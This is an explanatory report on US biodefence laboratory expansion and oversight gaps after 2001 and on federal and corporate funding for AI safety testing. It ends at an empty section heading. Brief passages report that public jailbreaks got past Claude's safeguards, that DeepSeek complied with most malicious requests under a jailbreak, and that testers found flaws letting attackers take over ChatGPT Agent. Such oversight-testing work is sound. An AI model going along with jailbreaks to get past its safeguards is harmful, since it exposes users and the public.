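Compound 19 stopped making anthrax, although the army lobbied to restart production. In 1981 Brezhnev ordered the weapons equipment moved to Stepnogorsk, in the deserts of northern Kazakhstan, mainly because the West was now watching Sverdlovsk. The new plant would be run by Biopreparat instead of the army, because an agency that looked civilian was easier to hide.

The new site was safer in some ways. It was ten miles from the nearest town, and its builders cleared the surrounding land of vegetation, partly because hosing down contaminated bushes in Sverdlovsk was believed to have spread the spores. The bare ground also gave guards a clear view of intruders. Alibek, who took charge there, says he asked around about Sverdlovsk and applied some of the lessons at his facilities. Accidents continued. Hollon's *Ken Alibek* describes a 1983 leak at a plant Alibek directed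 that grew tularemia, another germ weapon. Alibek went alone into a room that might have been contaminated.

The programme did not shrink after the leak. According to Wampler and Blanton, the Stepnogorsk plant could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, and these were three times as lethal as Sverdlovsk's. In April 1992 Yeltsin promised pensions to the families of the Sverdlovsk dead, but nine years later the survivors had apparently not received the pension increase.

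## American biodefence laboratories after 2001

After President Nixon ended the American offensive germ weapons programme in 1969, the Army went on studying such weapons for defence, mainly at Fort Detrick in Maryland. A week after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody began posting letters containing dried anthrax spores to journalists and senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of work at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The government responded by paying for many more laboratories to study such germs. The FBI later concluded that the spores had come from one of the government's existing laboratories.

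### What the government spent

Federal spending against biological weapons rose almost at once. The table combines two counts of it. The first includes military programmes and comes from two reports by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group: *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) and its sequel, *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008). The second covers civilian biodefence and comes from Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013).

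| Fiscal year | Including military ($ billion) | Civilian ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | 24.4 for 2001 to 2005 together |
| 2002 | 5.0 | |
| 2003 | 5.6 | |
| 2004 | 7.2 | |
| 2005 | 9.5 | |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 2007 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| 2008 | 6.5 (estimate) | 5.5 |
| 2009 | 9.0 (request) | 8.2 |
| 2010 | | 5.7 |
| 2011 | | 5.7 |
| 2012 | | 5.6 |
| 2013 | | 5.9 (estimate) |
| 2014 | | 6.7 (request) |

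The peaks in 2005 and 2009 come mostly from Project BioShield, a ten-year fund for buying vaccines and drugs, which Congress financed in a few large sums. Without it, the first column would show 7.0 for 2005 and 6.8 for 2009. Spending therefore jumped to a new level within about a year and stayed near it for more than a decade.

All these totals depend on what one counts. The defence think tank CSBA put the 2007 total at about $8 billion, about 330% more in real terms than before the attacks (*Avoiding the Plague*). About 88% of the civilian money requested for 2014 was for programmes that also had other purposes, such as basic research on infectious disease.

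### Biosafety levels and the number of laboratories

American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL), depending on the germ and what they do with it:

- **BSL-1** is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. An open bench and a sink are enough.
- **BSL-2** is for germs that cause disease but are usually treatable or hard to catch through the air, such as salmonella. Staff use safety cabinets for work that might create splashes or spray.
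- **BSL-3** is for germs that can kill people who inhale them, such as tuberculosis. Air flows inwards through two sets of doors, so it does not leak into the corridor.
- **BSL-4** is for deadly germs with no reliable vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply, or work through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets.

"High-containment" means BSL-3 and BSL-4. Scientists usually handle large amounts of anthrax, or any anthrax that might get into the air, at BSL-3.

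Between 2002 and 2004 the institute agreed to fund two national and nine regional high-containment laboratories. Universities, states and companies built others. There is no reliable total, so GAO counted laboratories registered to handle "select agents", the germs and toxins that the government regulates most strictly. It found 415 in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008, and its *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) gives 1,495 for 2010. The Scientist's 2017 figure of 276 is probably for registered institutions, many of which have several laboratories. GAO reported in 2007 that the number of BSL-4 laboratories had risen from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still being planned.

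### Nobody in charge of the total

In 2007 the Government Accountability Office asked 12 federal agencies which of them kept track of the country's biodefence laboratories, and none had that responsibility. Each agency built what it needed for its own mission with whatever money Congress gave it, and nobody worked out how many laboratories the country needed in total.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the president's national security adviser name one body to estimate the combined risk of all the laboratories and develop national standards for designing, building and running them. The adviser's staff replied that putting resources into such a body was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". When GAO asked what criteria they had used, the staff did not explain and referred further questions to the White House science office.

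The science office thought a government-wide evaluation of laboratories would be too broad and cumbersome, though it accepted milder recommendations in 2013. It also denied that there had been an expansion, or that any expansion had raised the overall risk. GAO replied that if every laboratory has some chance of an accident, more laboratories mean more accidents. That is right if the older laboratories stay as they were. But the number of laboratories rose by about 10% between 2008 and 2010, so the total risk would have fallen if better equipment had cut the average risk per laboratory by more than about 9%. Nobody had the data to settle this, and collecting it would have been part of the evaluation GAO wanted.

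GAO cited a power failure at a new BSL-4 laboratory in Atlanta as an example of what national standards might prevent. The laboratory belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Builders digging next door had earlier cut a buried grounding cable. The CDC's managers had not noticed, and local building codes did not require anyone to check the cable. No germs escaped. The main American manual on laboratory safety gives advice on design and construction, but it is not binding.

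In 2014 GAO still found laboratory oversight fragmented and dependent on self-policing, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. GAO's 2017 summary, *High-Containment Laboratories*, adds that the programme for select agents let some agencies oversee their own laboratories, so its oversight was not fully independent. By December 2025 the government had carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations GAO had made over the past decade on the safety and security of pathogen research, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), but the recommendation for a single oversight body was still outstanding. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) lists one common federal system as an option for Congress to consider.

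### A threat, but not a race

The people who argued for this spending were worried about terrorists and hostile states. The discovery of the huge Soviet programme behind the Sverdlovsk leak had already worried American officials in the 1990s, and the letters proved that an anthrax attack could work. This threat argument depends on somebody being able and willing to attack. The race argument needs a rival that is close or ahead, and a terrorist group with anthrax is not competing to build better vaccines.

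The two arguments can have similar effects because both make delay look dangerous. A safety review that holds up a vaccine for a year leaves people unprotected for that year, whether or not another country is working on the same vaccine. But a biodefence laboratory also has an unusually strong reason to be careful, since an accident could release the germ it is supposed to protect people from. That might have led to a programme like the Navy's SUBSAFE, but the laboratories belonged to a dozen agencies and many universities, states and companies.

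In the first decade after 2001, officials came closest to making the race argument in 2009, when they turned down a safety measure on national security grounds. They did not name an adversary, though, or explain how a count of laboratories would help one. They also mentioned resources, which suggests that they may simply have had other uses for the staff.

### The Army scientist

In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins had killed himself a few days earlier, as prosecutors were preparing charges. Investigators had traced four genetic variants in the letter spores to a flask he was responsible for. They also pointed to late nights he had spent alone in the laboratory just before the letters were posted, and suggested that he had feared for the future of his vaccine programme.

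The case never went to trial. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which the FBI had asked to review the science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask but that science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. More than a hundred other people had access to material from the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have dried so much anthrax without anyone noticing. The FBI had earlier spent years wrongly suspecting Steven Hatfill, a former Fort Detrick scientist, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

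If the FBI was right, the attack that started the expansion came from inside the American defence programme, and training thousands more people to handle such germs increased the number who could carry out a similar attack. In response to that danger, President Obama ordered tighter security for the most dangerous germs in 2010, and new rules for the laboratories and their staff followed in October 2012. These rules were mainly meant to stop theft and misuse, and background checks do not screen out honest scientists who make mistakes.

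### Atlanta, Dugway and Fort Detrick

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax bacteria that its staff believed were dead to other CDC laboratories with a lower biosafety level. The scientist who prepared the bacteria had used a method that nobody had shown would kill anthrax spores, and had checked for growth after 24 hours instead of 48. About a week later a colleague noticed bacteria growing on a plate that should have been sterile. The CDC at first thought about 75 of its staff might have been exposed. Many took antibiotics, and none fell ill.

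The CDC's investigation found that the main cause was the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. It also found that the experiment could have used a harmless strain of anthrax. Neither precaution would have cost much, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for the accident. In July the CDC stopped its high-containment laboratories from shipping such material while it reviewed their procedures. It had just learned that another of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu.

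In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army testing site in Utah. Dugway irradiated spores to kill them and sent them to laboratories developing detectors and other defences, but some of the spores it sent over about a decade were still alive. The Pentagon's review that July counted 86 laboratories that had received live spores, some of them abroad, and the total later rose to nearly 200 as the Pentagon traced samples that recipients had passed on. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

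More than half of the batches still in stock at Dugway contained live spores. The review found that there was no agreed scientific standard for how much radiation was enough to kill the spores, and that Dugway's tests were not sensitive enough to detect small numbers of survivors. A modest research programme could have closed this gap in knowledge. GAO's proposed standards for buildings would probably not have prevented the mistake, but an agency responsible for safety in all the laboratories might have noticed that each one used a different method.

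The third case was at Fort Detrick, where flooding in May 2018 damaged the steam plant that sterilised waste water from the high-containment laboratories. The Army's scientists switched to a chemical system that was more complicated to run. In July 2019, after inspectors found leaks and staff who were not following the rules, the CDC ordered the institute to stop its work on select agents. Full operations did not resume until spring 2020. The Army reported no danger to the public. The New York Times reported that the CDC cited "national security reasons" for not releasing more information about its decision.

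The shutdown is evidence that the system could work. A civilian agency closed the Army's main biodefence laboratory for months, while officials were already describing China as a strategic rival. There is no record in any of the three cases of anyone refusing a precaution because an enemy was ahead.

### Money for studying accidents

There is no reliable figure for American spending on biosafety research, such as tests of how well different methods kill spores. In Sell and Watson's list of programmes devoted entirely to biodefence, only one line has "biosafety" in its name, and it belongs to a Pentagon programme that mainly helped laboratories in former Soviet countries. That line also paid for detecting outbreaks, and received about $550 million up to 2009, roughly 1% of the $49 billion spent on civilian biodefence over the same period.

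Laboratories also pay for filters, training and inspections out of their ordinary budgets, so the 1% figure greatly understates total spending on safety. It does suggest that little of the money was for research into which precautions work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's separate criticism, that "prevention" received less than 2%, refers to preventing countries and terrorists from getting biological weapons.

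Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, found that neither Congress nor the White House budget office officially tracked these programmes as a whole. More accurate spending figures would require better accounts. They estimated spending on all health emergencies at $12.9 billion for 2017, of which around 13% was for bioterrorism.

### China and the biotechnology race

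In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, argued that the United States was in a biotechnology race with China. It reported that China had prioritised the field for 20 years and was close to taking the lead. It thought the United States had about three years to respond, and asked for at least $15 billion over five years.

The commission also wanted simpler routes to market, with exemptions for products that regulators already know well. It used rivalry to argue for less regulation, but these changes concern products such as modified crops and industrial microbes much more than laboratories that handle anthrax. The same report asked Congress to promote safe and secure research. In December 2025 Congress put several of the commission's proposals into its annual defence law, along with limits on federal business with Chinese biotechnology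 companies. Those limits protect data and supply chains but do little about laboratory accidents.

A month after the commission reported, President Trump took the opposite approach and ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a germ new or stronger abilities that make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. The government had already paused some of this work in 2014, for influenza and two coronavirus diseases. Many supporters of the new order suspected that Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory in China, although others think the evidence points to infected animals. The order named China as an example of a country where the United States should not fund such research.

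The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a detailed policy, but the policy took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for work that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ more transmissible, helping it resist drugs and recreating an extinct one. A single independent body will review borderline projects. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal money for up to five years. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern" and requires laboratories elsewhere abroad to meet American safety standards.

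In the terms used for the other cases, the government is sacrificing a lot of performance, because it is giving up research that might have been useful. GAO found broad agreement that such experiments are risky, but no agreement on how far they have led directly to vaccines or treatments. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall believes it will frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general.

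The American Society for Microbiology used the threat argument against the ban, warning that it would weaken the nation's ability to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest "in facilities and training" so that the work could be done safely. Segal is asking the government to spend more money on safety and give up less research for it. The society has an obvious interest in that choice, but Dugway is a good example of a problem that better methods would solve and a ban on enhancing germs would not affect.

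Less dramatic changes may do more to prevent ordinary accidents. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, proposed extending its biosafety rules from genetically modified material to all biological hazards (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The draft would require laboratories to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including possible exposures, and would reduce paperwork for low-risk work. Public comments closed on 19 October.

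Stricter rules would not necessarily put American laboratories at a disadvantage. GAO compared American biosafety guidance with that of ten other members of the G20 group of large economies, including China, and found similar key features in nine of them (CIDRAP's *Federal report*). But the American record shows that written guidance is weak evidence of what happens in a laboratory.

Threats are also bringing money and attention back to biodefence in general. The Trump administration is reviving biosecurity work it had cut, amid fears that AI could help people carry out biological attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. In September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged the president to rebuild the White House's own biodefence capacity. Watson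 and Watson had called for a dedicated White House leader nine years earlier.

The new review body, due by mid-October 2026, will judge experiments. Nobody has asked it to decide how many laboratories the country needs or to inspect them, so it does not fill the gap GAO described. It also only advises, and the agency that wants to fund the work makes the final decision. A review should normally take no more than 90 days, but agency heads can request one within 30 if they think the benefits exceed the risks and the research is "critical to national security". An agency head who believed China was about to pull ahead could use that exception to shorten a safety review by two months.

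## Public money for AI safety: the American federal testing centre

Since late 2023, a small US federal office has tested the most powerful AI models for danger, whereas no federal office oversees all the biodefence laboratories. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has since asked Congress to more than double its budget so that American AI can dominate foreign competitors.

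The testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's units of measurement and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator. Its AI testers have relied on voluntary agreements for access to models before release, and a bad result does not oblige a company to hold a model back.

### What the institute tested

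Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before release. Over the next few months the institute and its British counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1.

In a test of this kind, called an evaluation, the testers give the model difficult tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer system or troubleshooting a failed biology experiment, and compare its results with those of earlier models or human experts. They also try "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. In November 2024 the institute reported that, in most cases, publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards of Claude, a model made by Anthropic, a leading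 American company.

Most of these tests were already about national security. The institute's remit was wider and included guidance on faked images, and NIST's general advice on AI risk covered discrimination and misinformation. Biden's officials also defended the work on competitive grounds, saying that safety would make people trust AI and that trust would lead more people to use it.

### Vance in Paris and the new name

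Vice-President JD Vance took nearly the opposite view at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". He promised that the United States would keep its lead, and warned other countries against relying on technology from authoritarian governments. Even without foreign rivals, he thought heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and he suspected big companies of asking for safety rules to keep out smaller ones. Vance added that he was not dismissing all safety concerns, and he did not propose closing the institute.

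But the institute was in trouble. Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February, and the government-wide dismissals of probationary employees threatened many of its staff. In March Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's outside research partners no longer included "AI safety" among the skills it wanted, and instead included a request to work on reducing "ideological bias".

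The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the new name on 3 June 2025. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute's standards were voluntary. Lutnick told the renamed centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for back doors in foreign models and oppose foreign regulation that he considered a burden on American companies.

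Somebody has to look for a danger before anyone can demonstrate it, and the dangers of future models are the hardest to demonstrate in advance. This is a drawback of limiting the office to "demonstrable" dangers, even though the limit sounds reasonable on a budget of about $10 million a year.

The White House set out its reasoning in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan describes a race for global dominance in AI, and much of it is about removing rules, building data centres and exporting American technology. It also gives CAISI more work, evaluating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for national security risks and checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The plan recommends research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable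 systems. It directs NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

The people in charge therefore made the race argument as openly as Kennedy had in 1962. They used it against regulation and a broad idea of safety, but kept the testing.

### Money and staff

Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024. Biden asked for nearly $50 million for 2025, but Congress never passed a regular budget for that year. For 2026, Congress again allowed up to $10 million. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the wording, which gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research as a whole but CAISI only "up to" $10 million, with no guaranteed minimum.

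NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's present budget slightly higher, at $11 million. It counts staff only for all of NIST's AI work together:

| Fiscal year | All NIST AI work ($ million) | Full-time staff, all AI work | Testing centre alone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 51.0 | 67 | no separate figure |
| 2026 | 56.0 | 82 | 11 |
| 2027 (request) | 73.0 | 111 | 27 |

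In 2025 NIST committed only $38.2 million of its $51.0 million for AI. The $12.8 million left over was more than the centre's yearly budget. NIST gives no reason, but the government had frozen hiring for most of that year, which makes it hard for an office to spend its money. NIST expects to commit $70.0 million in 2026, more than Congress granted for the year, so the 2025 underspending looks like a deferral rather than a cut.

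### The 2027 request

For 2027 the Trump administration wants to cut NIST's budget by 28%, from $1,184 million to $854 million. Both figures exclude earmarks, the projects that members of Congress add for particular places. More than half of the saving would come from ending a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers. Quantum research would lose about a third of its money. Research on fires and disaster resilience would lose nearly a fifth, or about $10 million, although another kind of safety research would grow.

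AI is the only field for which NIST asked for more money. It wants the increase to speed up innovation, spread American AI around the world and secure "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

NIST's formal request puts the centre's new budget at $27 million, but the NIST slides in Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) put it at $28 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) helps to explain the difference. NIST's AI work as a whole would gain $17 million, of which about $16 million is for the centre and almost $1 million covers rising costs across all the AI programmes. The slides apparently count the whole $17 million as the centre's, so $27 million is the better figure.

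About $11 million of the new money would pay for rapid tests of what American and foreign models can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. Another $5 million would fund research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Both sums are safety spending if testing counts as a safety measure, but the second also pays for promotion.

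The request would create 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists and two senior specialists in cyberattack. These specialists would earn about $144,000 to $169,000, which is good pay for government, but leading AI companies pay such people several times as much. None of the posts has "alignment" in its title, though the research scientists could work on it. Because hiring takes time, NIST expects the 34 posts to provide only 25 people's worth of work in the first year.

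NIST proposes to measure the results by counting published reports on frontier models. It promises eight in 2027 and 12 a year by 2029 with the extra money, compared with four and five without it. The centre would therefore spend $16 million more to publish four more reports in 2027, or $4 million for each additional report. Much of its work presumably stays confidential, so the true cost per test must be lower. A count of reports also doesn't show whether the centre found a serious fault or got a company to fix it.

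Even eight reports a year is few when companies release new models every few weeks. The budget also introduces a government-wide rule against paying to publish research unless a law requires the publication or an agency has approved it beforehand. The rule's stated purpose is to cut academic publishing costs, and CAISI can post a report on its own website for almost nothing. But the rule still gives officials another chance to delay an unwelcome result.

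### What Congress did with it

Like Trump's officials, outside groups asked for the money in the name of competition. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations told the House Appropriations Committee in a letter that NIST's work on AI testing and security was critical to "maintaining the United States' edge" (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, which worry about much more than China. They evidently thought that an appeal to American leadership would work best on this Congress.

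The House and Senate committees both rejected most of the cut to NIST:

| | NIST without earmarks ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2026, approved by Congress | 1,184 |
| 2027, White House request | 854 |
| 2027, House committee | 1,025 |

The Senate committee's bill, released in November, has $1.1 billion for NIST, though that total may include earmarks. The $175 million for small manufacturers accounts for almost all of the difference between the House and White House figures. The House gave NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than Trump had asked for. An agency total does not show how much CAISI would get, but a higher total makes it easier to find $16 million without taking it from another laboratory.

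Appropriations committees in both chambers gave competition as a reason for their spending. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* describes the bill as investing "in efforts to counter Communist China". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* says its support for AI research at NIST and two other agencies is meant to make America more competitive.

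A separate bill would give the centre a basis in law, so that a later president could not simply close it. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The appropriations committees would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending.

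The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called his own figure "insufficient" and proposed amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and lift a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments, saying nobody yet knew how much money the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but feared endangering the bill. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a larger draft law that would combine a permanent centre and safety provisions for frontier models with a ban on many state AI laws. That law might lead to more federal testing but fewer binding rules.

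None of this had produced extra money by 19 November, when Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described funding levels as still unsettled. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's rate, so CAISI is probably still working with about $11 million. The president, the committee chairman and the bill's sponsor all want it to have more. The delay affects every federal agency when Congress is late in passing spending bills, and it has nothing to do with China.

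### The British institute and the Genesis Mission

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name and narrower remit closely resemble the American ones.

The British institute has a much larger budget. The British government started its predecessor with £100 million in 2023, and the institute has since put its own funding at about £66 million a year. That is roughly $86 million, almost eight times CAISI's current budget and about three times what Trump has requested for it. Because the American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, Britain spends some 60 times as much as the United States relative to the size of its economy, and would still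 spend about 25 times as much if Congress granted the whole request.

The comparison is a little unfair because the British figure includes grants to outside scientists, and in the United States the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation also pay for some research on making AI reliable. But differences in accounting are much too small to explain the gap. Although the British institute calls its work "security", it also kept working on the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI, and in July 2025 it and several partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

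The US federal government has promised far more money for using AI than for testing it. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, pledged $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme to bring AI into government-backed research. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding falls.

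| Spending | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $11 million | Testing models, and voluntary guidelines and standards |
| CAISI, 2027 request | $27 million | The same, with more rapid tests, more published reports and more study of Chinese models |
| All NIST AI work, 2027 request | $73 million | CAISI, plus research on measuring AI's performance, reliability and security |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Testing, research on safeguards and control, and grants |
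| Genesis Mission pledge | $5 billion | Research awards, data sets and facilities for using AI in science |

The $5 billion pledge is about 185 times the sum requested for CAISI. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because much of the pledge is existing research money under a new heading, and it may cover more than one year. The Genesis Mission is also not mainly about building more powerful models, so not all of the money is spending on the race. But Kratsios did not announce a share for safety, and even 1% would be $50 million, nearly twice the centre's requested budget.

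### Is it still a safety budget?

The request could be good news for safety. If a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a test will show it whether the tester wants to protect the public or to beat China. The Navy's military reasons for funding SUBSAFE did not make its sailors less safe. CAISI has also kept testing American products. In September 2025 OpenAI said the centre's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. The company fixed them within a day.

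The Action Plan also supports this view. It treats models that nobody understands or can control as a military problem, so an official who cares only about national security still has a reason to study them. Trump's officials have asked for more money for the centre than Congress ever gave it under Biden.

The other reading is that the centre will now neglect dangers that don't involve a rival such as China. A chatbot that harms a depressed teenager or a hiring program that discriminates doesn't fit easily under national security. Studying accidents in ordinary use is also hard to justify on those grounds, unless they happen in a power station or on a battlefield. Other NIST staff could study these dangers, but the White House has told the agency to remove some of these topics from its guidance.

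The purpose of the money may also affect which results the public sees. CAISI's best-known report under its new name, published in September 2025, was about the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. This comparison is useful to anyone choosing a model. Lutnick commented that "American AI dominates". The 2024 report on Claude was much less flattering to a leading American company.

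An office that promotes American AI has little incentive to report that an American model is dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely for that reason. CAISI does not regulate anyone, so its conflict of interest is milder, but an office that has to justify its budget by American companies' success can hardly provide independent oversight.

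The favourable reading seems right about cyberattacks and weapons, which account for most of what the centre has tested under either name. The race argument has protected that testing and may yet double it, but it protects testing on other subjects much less. If officials decided that China had fallen far behind, or that a particular test embarrassed American companies, nobody could use the stated reason for the money to object to a cut.

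### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is also supposed to protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans, and to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

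Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, will lead the task force with Clayton, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists the treasury secretary and Vance. None of these six officials runs NIST or CAISI.

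Leadership comes first in the task force's instructions, though protecting Americans' interests could include testing AI for danger, and an intelligence director is well placed to learn what foreign models can do. Fortune reports no budget for it. The task force can ask agencies to work together but cannot pay for CAISI's 34 new posts, which still depend on Congress passing a budget.

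## AI companies: safety spending, pauses and the China argument

The federal testing centre can only advise, so AI companies decide how much to spend on making their models safe. They publish very little about this spending. In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its training because of safety problems, and the head of its rival Anthropic called on the industry to slow down.

### What companies disclose

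There is no reliable dollar figure for what any leading AI company spends on safety. The closest is a percentage from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how the company divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

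The estimate covers only one week, and Anthropic made it itself. It also leaves out staff. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. Two news reports give different explanations of a second figure, 12%. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research computing that went to AI-driven research. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, describes it as safety's share within that AI-driven research, which would be twice safety's share of research as a whole.

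Company accounts help even less. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were reportedly $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A payment to Microsoft could cover a safety test or a chatbot's answer to a customer. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

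In the best-known promise of computing power for safety, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its alignment team over four years. It made the pledge in July 2023 and reportedly never delivered. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". His complaint, which was not about China, was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

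The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company triples its computing power every year, 20% of one year's total is less than 1% of the total three years later.

Outsiders have tried counting publications instead. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Readers soon pointed out that the count had missed a separate site where Anthropic puts much of its alignment work, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots. The worst flaw is that companies keep secret most of their research on making models more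 capable, so a company that published only safety research would score 100% even if it did very little.

Better figures would require an auditor. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and let a third party check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), gives an illustrative report in which 64% of computing power goes to capabilities research, 19% to customers and 4% to other research, including safety. In that example, the other research is about 6% of all research, the same share as in Anthropic's estimate.

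### How companies use the China argument

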